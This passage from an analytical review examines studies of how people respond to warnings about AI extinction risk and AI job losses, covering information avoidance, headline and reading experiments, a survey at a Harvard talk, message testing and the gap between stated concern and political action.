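| In the following weeks | Interest stays low | Interest falls back towards its old level | Interest stays low |
| When the next big warning comes | People skip it again | Interest rises again, if the news seems new | No change unless coverage spreads |

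The search records fit the middle column best. Interest in extinction rose in May 2023, fell back, and reached a smaller peak two years later. Coxon's audience fits the first row of that column, but without later figures we can't tell whether his readers moved on. Searches were very low between peaks, which fits either of the other columns. The last of these is the more likely, because half of Americans mostly come across news by chance.

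Refusal has the least support from these records. The only direct sign of it is the small drop in clicks on frightening headlines at Upworthy. Surveys show that many people avoid upsetting news, but nobody has shown that they avoid AI stories in particular. The poll on AI fatigue seems to be about something else.

Total clicks on a story can rise even when some readers avoid it out of fear. Suppose a newspaper shows a headline about AI to 10 million people and 150,000 click on it. It then shows a more alarming version to a similar audience. One in ten of the people who would have clicked, or 15,000, are now too frightened to do so, while clicks from everyone else rise by 15%. The newspaper records 155,250 clicks, an increase of 3.5%. An editor would conclude from this total that alarming headlines work, but a psychologist who could identify the 15,000 would find a clear case of the ostrich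 effect.

Moving on from a story can be a way of avoiding information. Golman and colleagues count inattention and forgetting as forms of avoidance. A reader who closes an article halfway through because it makes her feel sick is avoiding the rest, but a website would record the same visit if she had stopped there because she understood the argument and had to collect her children from school.

A newspaper whose subscribers log in could separate many of these cases, because it records which headlines each reader saw, which articles she opened and how far she scrolled. On one day, its researchers could randomly vary whether the top AI story on each reader's front page was about extinction or data centres. Over the next month, they would show everyone the same selection of other AI articles and count how many each reader opened. Readers who got bored would lose interest after either story.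 If those who saw the extinction story opened fewer articles about AI's dangers but just as many about its uses, the warning had put them off reading about the dangers. Here too, researchers would need each reader's own estimate of the risk to tell whether she avoided the articles out of dread or because she didn't believe the warning.

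## Experiments that show people AI warnings

Most experiments on AI warnings use forced exposure, so they can test only how people respond to a warning they have read. Golman and colleagues count biased dismissal as a form of avoidance. If most people protect themselves this way, reading that AI could kill everyone should leave them no more convinced of the danger than before, and perhaps less.

### Headlines about extinction

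*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines presenting AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with the opening text of its story. Others read five about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

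People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, about what would result if one reader in four moved up one point. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale in June. The difference there was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

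On average, the headlines didn't backfire. But these ratings measure what people think AI could do, and someone can give a higher rating without feeling more afraid. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports only the results on beliefs.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and found no consistent sign that it does. In February, readers of the extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In May, readers of these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance, but there was no such drop in the larger June experiment. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one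 danger means worrying less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the finding for individuals but leaves open whether talk of extinction distracts regulators and funders from present harms.

In every group, participants thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They also thought a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as the present harms, which is very strange if taken literally. The ten-point scale may be partly responsible, because it leaves little room above a harm that people already rate as serious, but some participants may also never have pictured the catastrophe.

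### A longer read

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found that it makes little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all in a single session, the researchers gave another 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage compared the power AI might soon have with that of nuclear weapons. Participants, all living in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading.

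Readers came away with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they did not. It was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and about 37 for confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers grew more worried about humans losing control of AI, the question most closely related to extinction.

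The result on safety testing is less certain than the result on society, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. Confidence could appear to fall simply because the later questions invited gloomier answers. A real fall would be a problem for campaigners. In Witte's model, frightened people need a remedy, and a warning that weakens confidence in safety testing removes one of the few remedies they might have had in mind.

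Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test. Only 3 of the 100 Doomsday readers failed, compared with 82 of the 800 people who read neutral explanations of AI. If frightened readers had protected themselves by letting their attention drift, the Doomsday group should have failed more often. But the tests covered different articles, and most of the failures came from people reading about large language models, which may be a harder subject.

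### An audience that chose to come

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

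The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints, so a few people switching to the next range can move the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

| How much people had heard about the danger before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
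|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | 12 points up |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | 10 points up |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | 3 points up |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | 4 points down |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. Those who knew little changed their estimates most, as we would expect if they were learning something new, and none of them lowered their estimate. The fall in experts' estimates comes from two people.

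Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to give higher figures afterwards. The results also leave out 40 people who answered the survey before the event but not after it, including anyone who left because the talk upset them.

These people also chose to attend a talk about human extinction. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. That people who already thought the danger was large came to hear more fits Balietti and colleagues' model, in which pessimists want information. But many would also have come because they were interested in AI generally or were on the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. The survey can't show how people who would never attend such a talk would have reacted to it.

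### Eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* claims most directly that dread of death leads people to dismiss extinction warnings, and bases this claim on terror management theory. On this account, a slogan as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them disengage. The paper cites research on people's reluctance to talk about death, even with loved ones, and an advertising study in which reminders of death made people cling to their existing views. None of this research is about AI, and the paper acknowledges that it lacks "direct experimental evidence" on that point.

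The paper's other two barriers, neither of which involves dread, are people's poor grasp of exponential growth and the fact that nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The first makes a story in which AI rapidly improves itself seem unrealistic. Films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine a takeover but make it look like fantasy.

*The Day After* is a difficult case for the theory because it showed Americans mass death and, according to the paper, still changed opinion and policy. The paper argues that nuclear destruction did not seem remote in 1983 because many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But if a film about mass death can mobilise people when the danger feels real, how remote the danger seems matters more than whether the film reminds people of death.

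The researchers then tested which messages might move people to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

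Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person sees a given message three or four times, usually alongside different ones. To get the simplest score, analysts take the number of times people picked a message as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, it would score 0.2. The method stops people from calling everything very important, as they often do on rating scales.

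Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

A low rank doesn't show that people avoid a message, because MaxDiff measures only how it compares with the others. Respondents have to pick a least compelling message every time, even if all four would have persuaded them. If every respondent found the extinction message slightly weaker than the other three, all of them would pick it as least compelling, even though it might have persuaded most of them to sign a petition if shown on its own. The ranking also can't separate people who dread extinction from those who don't believe in it, find it remote or see no use in a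 petition about it. Dread could even raise a message's score. Someone who would never open an article on extinction might pick that message as the most compelling because it frightens them more than the rest.

Other results from the same test fit poorly with the idea that fear of death made extinction messages score low. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in huge numbers, did better. Focus group participants brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine when discussing dangers to children. For jobs and children, messages that stressed the risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or told a vivid story, so people were not put off by threats in general. The paper itself attributes the low score to the danger of extinction being distant and abstract, without immediate personal stakes, and doesn't mention dread.

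Of the four people who worked on the paper, two are at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one is at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see the extinction messages fail. But an earlier Seismic survey had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the team wrote all 18 messages itself. With only three messages on each theme, one weak message can lower a theme's average a lot. A single line about an AI therapist did this to the mental health average, and better writing might similarly have raised the score for extinction.

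### Nearer dates

If extinction seems too remote to worry about, campaigners might tell people that it could happen soon. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this approach with job losses. In their experiment, described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), 2,440 American adults read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no forecast. The forecasts covered jobs from software engineering to nursing. The experiment took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*.

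Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, but they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Forecasts with nearer dates generally had no more effect than those with distant ones. In UC Merced's separate results for each date, only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss.

Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 easier to believe than 2026. Fear could produce the same result, because a threat two years away is more upsetting than one 36 years away and gives people more reason to reject it. If fear is the cause, people whose own jobs are in danger should reject the early date most, whereas anyone might doubt a bold forecast. ScienceBlog notes that the experiment didn't test how the forecasters' credibility affected people. The difference between the dates may also be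 small, since finding a significant effect for 2060 and no significant effect for 2026 doesn't establish that the two effects differ.

People could react with the same disbelief to a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030. An earlier date makes the danger less remote but the claim harder to accept, so a campaigner may gain nothing by using one.

### From concern to action

People can accept a warning and still do nothing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. The rest read no statement.

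Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points but had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only about 3% signed the real Change.org petition linked at the end of the survey.

Avoidance can't easily explain that drop from 43% to 3%. These people had just answered a long series of questions about AI and had said they wanted to sign. Some probably just wanted to finish the survey, and others may have said yes because it took no effort.

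For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner surveyed 3,012 German workers in 2022. They asked each worker how much of the work in their occupation machines could do, then told a randomly chosen group what share of their occupation's core tasks a computer or computer-controlled machine could already do, according to experts. On average, workers had guessed too low, especially in the occupations that were easiest to automate.

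Workers in those occupations who didn't receive the figure put their chance of taking further training at 37.6%, and those who received it put theirs 4.6 percentage points higher. Those who received it were also more willing to retrain for another career and to accept lower pay during training. In occupations that were hard to automate, the figure made almost no difference. The workers with the worst news therefore responded most, whereas they should have resisted it most if people reject bad news to protect themselves. Their earlier optimism seems to have come mainly from a lack of information.

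We can't be sure that having a remedy made the difference, because every worker in the experiment could train. The news also changed little beyond workers' intentions. When Lergetporer and colleagues offered information about courses and how to pay for them, workers who had received the figure requested this information no more often than the others. Respondents mostly said that money, a lack of support from employers and a lack of time keep people from training.

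People who worry about their jobs may not turn to politics either. Those in the focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. This is a problem for campaigners who hope the top-scoring messages will bring people into politics.

### The people who would have turned away

Except at Harvard, participants in these experiments did not choose to read the warning. Battiston and colleagues let people continue only after they had correctly answered questions about the statement. Requiring people to read a text makes sense for measuring its effect on readers, but it mixes people who would have read the warning on their own with people who would have avoided it.

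Suppose 70 of every 100 people would choose to read a story about extinction and 30 would skip it. An experiment makes all 100 read it, and their average rating of the danger rises by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, about as much as Hoes and Gilardi found. The average would be the same whether everyone's rating rose by 0.25, or the willing readers' ratings rose by 0.4 while the other 30 people reacted defensively and their ratings fell by 0.1. A campaigner would gain by getting the story to more people in the first case, but in the second she would make the people she newly reached a little harder to persuade.

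Researchers could separate the two cases by asking people whether they want to read the warning and then deciding at random whether to show it, much as Balietti and colleagues did with the figures on air pollution. They could then compare the warning's effect on people who wanted to read it with its effect on those who didn't. None of the experiments on AI described here did this.

The group sizes in Battiston and colleagues' final sample are weak evidence about who turned away. The sample includes 3,304 people who read nothing, 2,773 who read the optimistic statement, 2,691 who read the balanced one and 2,650 who read the pessimistic one. If the survey assigned equal numbers to the four groups, between 16% and 20% of those who had to read a statement gave up. Nearly as many would have abandoned the optimistic statement as the pessimistic one, and the difference could be chance. That would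 mean most of them left because of the effort of reading and answering questions.

Forcing participants to see a warning is less of a problem when studying whether people dismiss it. The samples include people who would normally have skipped the warning, so if people usually rejected it defensively, the averages should not have moved towards it, but they mostly did, at least for beliefs. A minority may still have rejected the warning, as in the example.

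People who start out hopeful have the most to lose from bad news. Battiston and colleagues asked participants what they expected AI to do to jobs before showing them anything. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to cite job losses as a reason for politicians to act, and most of this effect came from people who had been optimistic. They gave up their optimism fairly easily once they had to read the case against it. However, this warning was about jobs, and people may be less willing to give up the hope that they and their children will survive.

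When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene. Ordinary forgetting is enough to explain this, because the optimistic statement, which had originally reduced the demand for intervention, lost its effect too. If people had forgotten only the bad news because it was unpleasant, the optimistic statement should have kept its effect.
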